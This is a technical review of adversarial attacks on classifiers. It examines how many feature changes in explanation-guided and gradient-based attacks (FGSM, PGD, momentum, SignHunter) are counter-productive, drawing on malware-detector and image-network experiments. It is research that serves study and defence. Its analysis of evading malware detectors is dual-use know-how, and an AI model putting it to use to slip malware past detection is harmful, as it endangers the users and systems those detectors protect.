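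They also tested neural networks trained on real data. For each feature, they compared the average output after raising it by up to a tenth of its range with the average after lowering it by up to the same amount, and checked whether the attribution predicted which was higher. SHAP did little better than random guessing. LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to chance. This casts more doubt on the MNIST figure than on the malware figures.

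### Attacks guided by explanations

Amich and Eshete repeated their attacks, using explanations to choose which features to change. They generated an explanation for each original input and let the attack change only features that supported the true class, however weakly. They later based their EG-Booster method on this idea.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy after guided attack | High-correlation rate | Average error | Fall in average error (points) |
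|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 0% | 92.0% | 14.2% | 18.7 |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 0% | 96.3% | 6.0% | 32.9 |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 1.4% | 98.8% | 3.4% | 34.5 |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 0% | 48.5% | 51.3% | 9.4 |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 0% | 48.1% | 1.2% | 53.4 |
| EMBER | LightGBM | 27.2% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 4.8 |
| EMBER | Neural network | 11.7% | 97.8% | 2.7% | 2.2 |
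| MNIST | Neural network | 24.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 6.0 |

The average error fell by about 20 points, to 16%, and the average accuracy after the attack fell by 13 points. Four of the five CuckooTrace classifiers misclassified every attacked file.

Some of the fall in error was to be expected, because the same explanation method was used to choose the features and to evaluate the result. The additional evasions are better evidence, since they depend only on the classifier's labels. They show that the explanations contained useful information about which features to change. But the guided attacks also skipped features with zero weight, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding counter-productive changes.

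The logistic regression can be used to check LIME, because switching on a feature in this model always moves the score in the same direction, whatever the other features are. If LIME had given every feature the correct sign, the guided attack would have had an average error of zero. The average error was 6%, so LIME must have given the wrong sign to an average of 6% of the changed features, either before or after the attack. Amich and Eshete also attribute the remaining errors to the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP. Since LIME seems to have worked fairly well on this model, the 38.9% error in the unguided attack on it is probably the most trustworthy figure in the study.

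The result for extra trees, a fall of 53.4 points, accounts for a third of the average improvement, but it is puzzling. If only 1.2% of the changes were errors and every attack succeeded, nearly all files should have had a precision above 0.5, but only 48.1% did. Either about half or more of the changed features in the remaining files had zero weight, or one of the two figures is wrong. Many weights could be zero if LIME kept only a small number of features, but Amich and Eshete do not report a limit.

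### Why did the random forest still have so many errors?

Against the random forest, the guided attack raised the evasion rate from 81% to 100%, but the average error fell only from 60.7% to 51.3%. One possible reason is that each tree tests several features in turn, so the effect of one feature depends on others. A change that helps on the original file may hurt once the attacker has made other changes. If so, about half of the changes in the finished attacks could be counter-productive, but the other changes outweigh them. Amich and Eshete lean toward a similar interpretation and take the forest's high error rate as a sign of robustness.

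The other possibility is that LIME gave many features the wrong sign. A forest averages the outputs of many trees, so any one of the 1,549 features may barely affect the score, and random variation in LIME's sampling could then determine the sign of its weight. Random signs would produce an error rate of about 50% and a precision above 0.5 in about half of the files, close to the reported 51.3% and 48.5%. Amich and Eshete say that LIME's linear fit could make it less accurate and less stable for complex models such as random forests and extra trees. They give a stability figure only for SHAP on MNIST, where the values differed by about 1% on average over 100 runs on the same image.

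Later studies of LIME's stability point in different directions:

- *Extending XReason* (2025) explained the same network traffic records twice. SHAP gave identical results both times, while LIME's scores and rankings changed for every record. Neither agreed well with explanations that the study derived by formal proof: the average rank correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME.
- Patel explained a random forest's predictions about 120 people's incomes and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across reruns than Kernel SHAP. That model had only 12 features for LIME to score.
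- *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found that LIME's stability depended strongly on the type of classifier. It also tended to fall as the event records became longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for a tree-based model.
- *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compared LIME explanations of four tree-based models on business data. The random forest had the most stable explanations. On a credit dataset, for example, its stability score was 0.79, compared with 0.64 to 0.71 for the other three.

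The last result is evidence against LIME being especially unreliable for random forests. But the business datasets have at most a few dozen features, so LIME could still be unreliable with 1,549. A method can also be stable but inaccurate if it gives the same wrong sign every time. The explainer seems the more likely source of the forest's high error rate, mainly because both figures are so close to what random signs would produce, though the model may well have contributed too.

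Amich and Eshete could have settled the question by switching each added feature back to 0, one at a time, and checking the forest's score. Recording the score after each new feature during the attack would have taken even less work, because the attack already had to query the classifier repeatedly to see whether the label had changed. Those scores would have shown directly whether each feature helped, given the features already added.

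The remaining categories in the count are open to doubt, because a changed feature with a weight near zero is not necessarily neutral. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) altered features that SHAP or LIME had rated as nearly irrelevant in models of house prices and wine quality. On average, 26% to 33% of these features still noticeably shifted the prediction or the explanation.

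In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) studied a version of SHAP that fills in missing features according to the values that usually accompany the known ones. They proved that a feature the classifier never uses can receive a positive value on one dataset and a negative value on another. A neutral change could then be counted as an error or a success depending on the data. They did not measure how often signs flip in practice, but when they added exact copies of 20 features to a malware dataset, the originals lost about half their credit while the detector's performance stayed the same. This doesn't undermine the 2021 malware figures, which used LIME, but it matters for anyone who repeats the count with SHAP.

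Attackers can also manipulate explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) concludes that explanation methods are vulnerable to such attacks. It is one of the comparisons that led Amich and Eshete to choose LIME for malware, and they accept that manipulated explanations could distort their metrics. Their own attacks did not target the explanations, so ordinary inaccuracy in the explanations is probably the larger problem in their results.

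### Later counts

No comparable count seems to have appeared between 2022 and 2026 for any attack, gradient-based or not, although a study that used different terms would be easy to miss. In the closest earlier work, Xu and colleagues discarded the negative values that such a count would need. The share of counter-productive changes in strong gradient-based attacks is therefore still unknown. Measuring it for a small image would take little compute. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 785 runs of the classifier would give the leave-one-out effect of every change.

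## How can an attack succeed when many of its changes are counter-productive?

An attack that makes thousands of small changes can succeed with only a slight majority of them in the right direction. If some features matter far more than others, even a small minority of changes in the right direction can be enough. Simple arithmetic shows this for a linear model. The evidence for neural networks comes from research on gradient estimation, in which two groups deliberately corrupted part of an attack and measured how often it still succeeded.

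### Many features of equal weight

Suppose the margin is a linear function of d features whose weights all have the same size w, some positive and some negative. An attacker moves every feature by the same amount e, and a share p of these changes go in the right direction. Each of those raises the margin by ew, and each of the others lowers it by ew:

shift in margin = e × w × d × p − e × w × d × (1 − p) = e × w × d × (2p − 1)

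A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. If the attacker moves each one by 8/255 of its range, the shift depends on p as follows.

| Share of changes in the right direction | Number of counter-productive changes | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,536 | 0 |
| 55% | 1,382 | 9.6w |
| 60% | 1,229 | 19w |
| 75% | 768 | 48w |
| 100% | 0 | 96w |

If 60% of the changes help the attack, the attacker gets a fifth of the maximum shift. That is enough to evade the classifier if the margin started at −15w, even though more than 1,200 changes are counter-productive.

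Small effects add up across many features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that the L-infinity size of a perturbation does not grow with the number of features, while its effect on a linear model can grow in proportion to that number. The effect can also grow this way when an attack changes only 60% of the features in the right direction, since each extra feature still adds 0.2ew on average.

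The attacker still needs some information about the classifier, though the information about each feature can be poor. If the attacker picks all 3,072 directions at random, the shift is typically within about 1.7w of zero, and the chance of getting at least 55% of them right is less than one in ten million.

### Unequal weights

With equal weights, more than half of the changes have to be right. This is no longer necessary when the weights differ, because the shift is then

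shift in margin = e × (total weight of the features moved the right way − total weight of those moved the wrong way)

where each weight counts by its size, ignoring its sign. Suppose a tenth of the features carry nine tenths of the total weight, and the attacker is right about those and wrong about all the others. The shift is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the maximum. In the image above, with w now the average weight, that is 77w out of 96w, although 90% of the changes are counter-productive. An attacker who makes the opposite mistakes has 90% helpful changes and pushes the margin down by 77w.

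Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on the sum of its changes' effects, not on how many of the changes were in the wrong direction. For example, if 60.7% of the changes in Amich and Eshete's attacks on the random forest really were errors, the average helpful change in a typical successful attack needed only a little more than 1.5 times the effect of the average harmful one.

### Attacks with deliberately spoiled signs

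Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurate a gradient estimate an attacker needs when the model's internals are hidden. For 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, they took a single step of the fast gradient sign method, of size 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set a chosen share of the signs correctly and the rest at random. The correct signs were a random selection in one version and those with the largest gradients in another.

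When a randomly chosen 20% of the signs were set correctly and the rest were set at random, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were right and 40%, not 80%, were wrong, as in the third row of the table.

The treatment of the remaining signs makes a large difference. Under the linear model with equal weights, an attack with 20% of its signs set correctly has these average effects:

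| What happens to the other 80% | Share of features moved the wrong way | Average shift, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 40% | +20% |
| No change | 0% | +20% |
| Reversed signs | 80% | −60% |

Only the first row matches the experiment. The random changes cancel out on average, so in a linear model, leaving those features unchanged would work just as well. Reversing them would have made the attack move the classifier's score in the wrong direction.

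Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment on three networks, again with random signs for the remainder. The networks had ordinary training, and the images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They published a later version of the paper as *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*.

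| Dataset | Features | Change to each feature (scale 0 to 1) | Misclassified with the top 30% of signs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | about 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.047 | about 70% |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.05 | about 70% |

The "top 30%" are the signs of the gradient components with the largest magnitudes. Including those guessed correctly by chance, about 65% of all the signs were right. On ImageNet, that leaves around 94,000 changes per image that go against the gradient.

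Choosing the largest gradients produces a larger shift than choosing at random. A random 30% of correct signs produces 30% of the maximum shift on average, however unequal the gradients are. The top 30% produce a shift equal to their share of the total gradient size, which is always at least 30%. How much larger it is depends on the network. Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images and found no small group of pixels that accounted for most of the total gradient size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also found that most gradients within an image were of similar size. An image attack that succeeds with 90% of its changes counter-productive, as in the example above, is therefore possible in principle but probably unusual for networks like these.

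### How far to trust these results

The correct signs may have contributed little to some of the successes, because large random changes alone can fool a network. In *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues reached a 43.0% evasion rate on CIFAR-10 by moving every pixel value the full permitted distance in a random direction. The rate was 18.2% when they also chose the distances at random. The contribution of the correct signs should be measured as the increase over such a baseline, not as the whole 60% or 70%.

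The original experiment may also have included images that the network misclassified before the attack. About a fifth of the ImageNet images in the repetition were already misclassified. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly excluded such images and still got a curve similar to the original, so including them probably made little difference.

A more basic limitation is that a sign counts as "wrong" here if it opposes the gradient of the loss at the original image. This measure has the same weakness as gradient times change, and it uses the loss instead of the margin. The experiments therefore show that attacks can succeed with many wrong signs, but not how many changes in the finished attacks had a negative leave-one-out effect.

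Chen, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the right direction for changing a feature is not fixed. They ran 100 targeted attacks from random starting points on each of 1,000 ImageNet images and compared the signs of the perturbations. For 87.8% of the images, no two perturbations had more than about 55% of their signs in common. In a linear model, if two attacks move a feature in opposite directions, one of the changes must be counter-productive. If they did so for 45% of the features, an average of at least 22.5% of the changes in each attack would be counter-productive. In a neural network, opposite changes to the same pixel may both help, because the effect of each depends on the other changes in its attack. The differences in sign could come from counter-productive changes, interactions between features or both, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

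### When is there less room for error?

In the linear model with equal weights, let m be the amount by which the margin starts below zero. The attack succeeds as long as the share of counter-productive changes stays below

½ × [1 − m / (e × w × d)]

The fraction compares the distance the attacker has to cover with the greatest distance the changes could cover. If m is 10w in the 3,072-feature example, the attack can succeed with up to about 45% of its changes wrong. Cutting the step from 8/255 to 2/255 lowers this limit to 29%. With 784 features and the original step, the limit is 30%, and with 100 features the attack fails even if every change is right. These figures assume that each weight stays the same size, but a model with fewer features may give each one more weight.

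Having few features also makes the result depend more on luck. Suppose each change independently has a 60% chance of helping the attack, and all changes have effects of equal size. With ten changes, there is a 37% chance that no more than half help, in which case the changes have no net effect or a counter-productive one. With 100 changes the chance is about 3%, and with thousands it is negligible.

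As expected, misclassification fell considerably on both datasets when Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated their test with tighter, L2 limits on the size of the perturbation. These limits allowed changes of about 0.107 per pixel on MNIST and 0.009 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3 and 0.047 before. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 32% of images even with every sign correct, so there was no room for error on those images.

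The paper's own attack, SignHunter, shows roughly how accurate the signs must be in each setting. It flips the signs for the whole image, then for halves, quarters and smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if the loss does not fall. The number of queries to the model therefore shows how small the blocks became.

| MNIST network | Change per pixel | Average queries per successful attack | Pixels per block at that point |
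|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.3 | 11 | 98 |
| Ordinary training | 0.107 | 1,064 | 1 |
| Trained on attacked images | 0.3 | 233 | 7 |

The attack fooled the ordinary network on every image under the larger limit, usually long before it could have determined the direction for each pixel. Under the smaller limit, the average successful attack had started to test pixels one at a time. Individual attacks may vary widely around these averages, but the difference between the averages is large.

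The last row covers adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images to make it more robust. At the same limit of 0.3, successful attacks on this network needed about 20 times as many queries, which suggests that they had to get more of the signs right. Most attacks failed. SignHunter left the network with 91.5% accuracy, and a repeated attack that used exact gradients left it with 89.7%, so for most of these digits even correct gradient signs were not enough to fool the network.

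Not every kind of adversarial training has this effect. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked an ImageNet network that had been trained partly on attacks made for other networks. Its error rate rose from 27% to 91% within 1,000 queries, while each block still contained more than 500 colour values. Many of the signs inside those blocks were probably wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that, in other ImageNet networks, the signs of the largest gradients often change from one value to the next.

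The more recent evidence on robust networks is indirect. With up to 1,000 queries, the best attack that Liu and colleagues tested evaded an ordinary ImageNet network on 97.5% of images. The best evasion rates against adversarially trained networks were 50.5% on ImageNet and 22.5% on CIFAR-10. However, the networks had different designs, and the lower rates could mean that the signs were harder to find, that the attack could get fewer of them wrong and still succeed, or both. Liu and colleagues rely on the 2019 experiment for the claim that 20% to 30% of the signs are enough. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment on an adversarially trained network, though this would only require spoiling a known share of the signs and recording the margin at each level.

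## Why do gradient-based attacks make counter-productive changes?

A gradient-based attack moves each feature in the direction that should raise the classifier's loss. On a linear model with two classes, a plain sign step makes no counter-productive changes. Attacks on real classifiers make them because those classifiers are not linear, and because the attacks use shortcuts such as random starts, momentum and a loss that differs from the attack margin. Researchers have measured some effects of these causes, including oscillation and clipping, but apparently not how many counter-productive changes each cause produces. Most of the evidence comes from work on optimisation and on transfer between models.

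### The update rules

Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss at the input x, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any feature. The sign function turns positive numbers into +1 and negative ones into −1. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, write the main L-infinity attacks in one notation. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

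x′ = x + ε × sign(g(x))

The iterative version takes T steps of size α = ε/T and computes a new gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α × sign(g(xₜ))

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, usually starts from a random point within the permitted range. Its steps can be larger, so after each one it clips any feature that has moved too far back to the nearest permitted value:

xₜ₊₁ = clip[xₜ + α × sign(g(xₜ))]

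Momentum attacks replace the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

mₜ₊₁ = μ × mₜ + g(xₜ) / (sum of the absolute values in g(xₜ))

xₜ₊₁ = clip[xₜ + α × sign(mₜ₊₁)]

The decay factor μ sets how much older gradients count. The Nesterov variant computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, at xₜ + α × mₜ.

The Carlini-Wagner attack does not take signs. In its L2 form, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

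(L2 size of δ)² + c × max(−margin of x + δ, −κ)

Here the margin is the targeted one, c balances the two terms, and κ is the surplus margin the attacker wants. The exact minimum cannot contain a change with a negative leave-one-out effect, because undoing it would make the perturbation smaller and the margin larger. The attack finds only an approximate minimum, however, so some such changes may remain. Sign attacks have no mechanism for excluding them. Carlini and Wagner point out that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

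### The linear case

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss rises whenever the margin rises, so their gradients have the same signs. If the margin is linear and feature i has weight wᵢ, a sign step changes the margin through that feature by

ε × sign(wᵢ) × wᵢ = ε × |wᵢ|

This is never negative, regardless of the other features. Taking more steps makes no difference because the signs stay the same, and momentum only adds up gradients with matching signs. Every counter-productive change must therefore come from something this simple case leaves out.

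| Cause | Can it act alone in a two-class linear model? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature over a large step | No | Derived; turning gradients and oscillation measured |
| Equal steps for weak and strong features | No | Derived; effect on evasion rates measured |
| Random start | Yes | Derived |
| Momentum | No | Derived; effect on evasion rates measured |
| Clipping | No | Derived; share of features at the limit measured |
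| A loss other than the margin | No, but it can with three classes | Derived; effect on evasion rates measured |

### Curvature over a large step

Suppose the margin is −0.2 + a + b − 3ab, where the features a and b start at 0 and must stay between 0 and 0.5. The slope for a is 1 − 3b and the slope for b is 1 − 3a, so each feature becomes less useful as the other rises.

| a | b | Margin | Slope for a | Slope for b | Leave-one-out effect of each change |
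|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | +1 | +1 | no changes yet |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.1125 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 for a |

Increasing either feature looks helpful at the start, so a single sign step of 0.5 takes them to (0.5, 0.5). The attack succeeds with a margin of 0.05. But undoing either change alone raises the margin to 0.3, so each is counter-productive when the other is present. Undoing both returns the margin to −0.2, and the attack fails.

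Smaller steps do not solve the problem. With steps of 0.25, the attack first reaches (0.25, 0.25), where both slopes are still positive, and then (0.5, 0.5), where both are negative. It then alternates between these two points and never reaches the better one at (0.5, 0). Even with very small steps, it would settle near (0.33, 0.33), with a margin of about 0.13, because the two slopes are always equal and the features move together.

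The result also depends on when the attack stops. If the attack in the example checked the label after each step, it would stop at (0.25, 0.25), where both changes help. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard PGD implementations in three popular software libraries always run every step without this check. Without it, the attack in the example would end with two counter-productive changes after any even number of steps.

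Gradients change direction during real attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tracked PGD on a six-layer network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity between each gradient and the previous one stayed at about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The attack's direction was therefore fairly steady, but the cosine does not show for how many features the gradient changed sign.

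Doldo and colleagues studied oscillation more precisely by running PGD for up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 on 12 networks built to resist attacks. For many images on which the attack failed, PGD eventually returned to an earlier point and then repeated the same cycle forever. In one CIFAR-10 example with a cycle of two points, the cosine similarity between successive vectors of gradient signs settled near 0.7. Since every entry was +1 or −1, the signs for about 15% of the image's 3,072 features, or roughly 460, must have reversed at each step.

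These reversals concern each feature's last step, not its total change, so a pixel that alternates between ε and 0.75ε may still be helping the attack at both values. The cycles also come from failed attacks, while successful attacks needed a median of only two or three steps. Cycles were more common on some networks than on others. Stopping at the first repeated point saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet networks, but less than 2% on two of the four networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

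Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts its steps to avoid such cycles. It starts with steps of 2ε, adds momentum, and at set checkpoints can halve the step and restart from the best point so far (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Yet when Doldo and colleagues compared it with fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR networks, PGD fooled more images on five of them. They did not tune Auto-PGD, so this is weak evidence that it is worse, but it suggests that oscillation often does little to weaken an attack.

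### Equal steps for weak and strong features

A sign step moves a weak feature, whose slope is tiny, as far as a strong one, whose slope is steep. This does no harm in a linear model, but if the margin curves, the step is more likely to overshoot on the weak feature. Suppose a move of size e changes the margin by e − 2e² through a strong feature and by 0.1e − 2e² through a weak one. A sign step of 0.1 gains 0.08 from the strong feature and loses 0.01 from the weak one. If the steps are instead proportional to the slopes, at 0.1 and 0.01, both features help.

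The problem can get worse as the attack nears a peak. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrite the sign of a slope as the slope divided by its absolute value. A sign attack is then ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size for each feature, equal to α divided by the absolute value of that feature's slope. This step size grows without limit as the slope approaches zero, when the attack should be taking smaller steps.

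Making α smaller helps with curvature but not necessarily with the distortion from taking signs. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) derives a condition under which the better of two gradient directions stays better after the attack takes signs and clips. In that condition, the curvature term shrinks with the square of α, while the distortion and the better direction's advantage can both shrink in proportion to α, so the distortion can stay just as large relative to the advantage. This is a mathematical result, and the paper's experiments test only the complete attack.

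Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measure the distortion by the angle between the gradient and its signs. For D features,

cosine of the angle = (sum of |gᵢ|) / (√D × L2 length of g)

If the slopes followed a bell curve centred on zero, the angle between the gradient and the sign step would be about 37 degrees. A large angle means that the attack puts more of its movement into features that matter less. It does not make any change counter-productive, because a sign step still moves every feature uphill.

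Their simplest alternative keeps the relative sizes of the slopes and rescales the whole step to the L2 length of a sign step. A second version uses a different scale to balance step length against the distortion from clipping. They compared these with ten-step sign attacks on 1,000 images, with ε at 16 brightness levels out of 255. All were transfer attacks, in which images are altered using the gradients of one network (the substitute model) and then tried on other networks.

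| Attack built on Inception-v3 | Evasion rate on Inception-v3 | Evasion rate on Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign steps | 100% | 29.4% |
| Gradient-sized steps, same length | 100% | 41.9% |
| Gradient-sized steps, adjusted scale | 100% | 48.7% |
| Sign steps with momentum | 100% | 55.1% |
| Gradient-sized steps with momentum, same length | 100% | 56.2% |

The gain on Inception-v4 is large without momentum and almost disappears with it. Cheng and colleagues explain that accumulated gradients are so large that most pixels are clipped, which removes the differences in step size. They also chose the adjusted scale by testing it on the networks used for the comparison, so the results in that row are probably a little optimistic. Since every attack fooled Inception-v3 itself, the table cannot show whether gradient-sized steps made fewer counter-productive changes there.

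Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, provide a better test on the attacked model because they used robust networks on which many attacks fail. On one CIFAR-10 network, seven steps of ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 43.2%. Using raw gradients instead of their signs reduced it only to 44.5%, a slightly weaker attack. They blame clipping for part of this and propose a variant that keeps an unclipped copy of the perturbation, adds raw gradients to it, and clips only the version it feeds to the network. This variant reduced accuracy to 42.9%. In 19 comparisons across networks, datasets and values of ε, it matched or beat ordinary PGD, but by at most 1.2 percentage points. If sign steps do cause many counter-productive changes, avoiding them this way helps the attacker little on the attacked model.

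Sign steps also ignore how strong each gradient was at earlier steps. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) found that many accumulated gradient values were small in the first three of ten steps, although a sign attack gives them all a full step. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) gives an example where a feature's gradient is 0.70 at one step and slightly negative at the next, so the two sign steps cancel. The attack in that paper builds one perturbation for many images, and the weak reversal may only reflect a different batch. In an attack on one image, the later gradient is more up to date, so following it can be right even if it is small.

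### Random starts, momentum and clipping

A random start is the only cause in the table that can produce counter-productive changes by itself in a two-class linear model. It moves about half of the features the wrong way before the attack computes any gradient. Suppose the starting values are spread evenly between −ε and +ε and the attack takes steps of ε/4. After three steps, one feature in eight is still on the wrong side of its original value, and after four steps none is. In a neural network, features whose slopes keep changing sign may stay near their random starting values for much longer.

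A random start can also help. In the two-feature example, starting from (0.1, 0) makes the slopes unequal, and two steps of 0.25 with clipping move the attack to (0.35, 0.25) and then (0.5, 0), the point it otherwise misses. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary PGD worked best with a random start, while their two attacks with raw gradients did better from the original image. They did not measure how many of the random changes remained at the end of the attack.

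Momentum can keep the attack moving in a direction that no longer helps. With μ = 1 and steps of 0.25, the momentum attack in the example reaches (0.5, 0.5) after two steps, just like PGD. The third gradient points back, but the sum of all three still points forward, and clipping holds both features at 0.5. At the fourth step the sum is zero, so the attack doesn't move. It moves back to (0.25, 0.25) only at the fifth step, and therefore spends two extra steps at a point where both changes are counter-productive.

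*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced these attacks, tested decay factors from 0 to 2 with ten steps. Evasion rates on other networks peaked at around μ = 1, which weights all past gradients equally, and fell at higher values, which weight older gradients more than newer ones. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) found a similar peak on the attacked model for an unusual kind of adversarial example, and attributes the decline to old gradients obscuring the current one. These results fit the explanation above, but neither study measured the effects of individual changes.

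Combining gradients from several points near the current image can cause a similar problem. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that the combined direction could reverse after about seven of ten steps, which weakened the attack on other models.

Clipping can make one feature change counter-productive by preventing another change that the first depended on. Suppose a feature u contributes 0.5u − 2u² + 3uv to the margin, and the attack tries to raise both u and v from 0 to 0.5. If both move, u contributes +0.5, but if 0 is already the highest permitted value of v, clipping keeps v there and u contributes −0.25.

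Clipping is common in longer attacks. In the seven-step comparison by Yang and colleagues, 86.9% of pixels ended at the limit with ordinary PGD, compared with 70.6% for the variant that keeps an unclipped copy. Clipping also erases the record of how strongly earlier gradients pushed a feature, so one weak gradient in the opposite direction can move the feature a full step away from the limit. The unclipped copy prevents this, but it has the same drawback as momentum: a feature whose unclipped value is far past the limit stays at the limit long after its gradient has reversed.

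This cause cannot explain many changes in quick attacks. Doldo and colleagues started PGD from the original image and took steps of ε/4, so no feature could pass the limit of ε before the fifth step. At least half of the successful attacks on each network finished by the third step.

### A loss that is not the attack margin

With more than two classes, raising the cross-entropy loss can lower the margin even if every score is a linear function of the input. The gradient of the loss is

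sum over wrong classes k of pₖ × gradient of (score of k − score of the true class)

where pₖ is the probability of class k. The gradient of the margin uses only the wrong class with the highest score. Several weaker classes can therefore outvote the leading one.

Suppose the true class has a score of 2.0 and three wrong classes have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. Raising a feature by 0.1 lowers the first wrong class's score by 0.1, raises the other two by 0.1 and leaves the true class's score unchanged. This increases the cross-entropy loss, so the attack makes the change. But the highest wrong score falls from 1.0 to 0.9, so the margin (the highest wrong score minus the true class's score) falls from −1.0 to −1.1.

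An attacker can avoid the mismatch by maximising the margin directly. Doldo and colleagues tried Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and a rescaled margin, and on their networks it succeeded on nearly the same number of images with each. The choice of loss may still have affected which changes the attack made.

### Interaction in multi-step attacks

The two-feature example went wrong because its changes interacted, in that each reduced the value of the other. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, studied such interactions using the attack margin. For a smooth function, the interaction between two changes is approximately

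(change to feature i) × Hᵢⱼ × (change to feature j)

where Hᵢⱼ is a second derivative, the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j moves. H is the matrix of all these rates. In the example, H is −3 for the pair a and b, so the interaction is 0.5 × (−3) × 0.5 = −0.75.

They prove that an attack with many steps produces a larger average interaction than a single step of the same total strength. Two steps are enough to see why. If the attack adds α times the raw gradient at each step, the first step is αg. The slopes then change to about g + αHg, so the total perturbation is

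2αg + α²Hg

A single step of the same strength would be 2αg. The extra term from taking two steps moves the attack further on features that the first step made more useful, and less far on those it made less useful. For small steps, this term raises the total interaction by about 4α³ times the squared length of Hg, which cannot be negative.

In the example, two raw-gradient steps with α = 0.25 move the input first to (0.25, 0.25) and then only to about (0.31, 0.31), because the slopes have fallen. The interaction is −0.29 instead of −0.75, the margin is 0.13, and both changes are slightly helpful. Sign steps do not have this benefit, because one step of 0.5 and two of 0.25 both end at (0.5, 0.5), with the same interaction of −0.75. The proof leaves out signs and clipping, so it does not cover standard PGD.

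A follow-up by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, adds up the interactions over all pairs of features. Counting each pair in both orders and each feature's effect on itself, the total is δᵀHδ, which means the sum of δᵢ × Hᵢⱼ × δⱼ over all i and j. They compare a single step with infinitely many tiny ones and again find a larger total for the multi-step attack. Their proofs rely on four assumptions:

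- The network is a classifier with a cross-entropy loss.
- Terms beyond the second derivatives are small enough to ignore.
- The perturbation does not significantly change which units in the network are active.
- Signs and clipping do not matter for the comparison.

The third assumption limits what the theory can explain about counter-productive changes. Many networks use units that output either zero or their input. If none of these units switches on or off, the scores are linear functions of the classifier's input, and the margin over any one wrong class has no curvature. The interactions then come from the cross-entropy loss, which Zhang and colleagues use in place of the margin. They show that the total interaction in that loss cannot be negative under their assumptions, so the theory does not cover the two-feature example.

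The measurements are more informative here, because Wang and colleagues made them on the margin. They use a shortcut for the average interaction among n changes:

average interaction = average of (leave-one-out effect − effect alone) / (n − 1)

For PGD on four ImageNet networks, the average was positive, between 0.42 and 0.93. A typical change therefore helped more in the finished attack than it would have alone. This is some evidence that real multi-step attacks mostly avoid conflicts like the one in the example. But the average can be positive even if many leave-one-out effects are negative, and the published averages do not show how many are.

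### Transfer to another model

A feature change that helps the attack on the substitute model may hurt it on the target. If both models are linear binary classifiers, a sign step computed on the substitute is counter-productive on the target for every feature whose weights have opposite signs in the two models. The attack can still succeed when many of the signs are wrong.

Wang and colleagues argue that strong interactions make transfer harder because the changes fit the substitute too closely. They built attacks on two ResNet and two DenseNet networks, varied the penalty on the perturbation's size, and stopped each attack at the same L2 size. Attacks with larger average interactions on the substitute raised the target's margin less. The follow-up reports the same pattern on 50 ImageNet images. Each data point averages over all the images for one attack setting, so the correlation is not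 direct evidence about individual changes.

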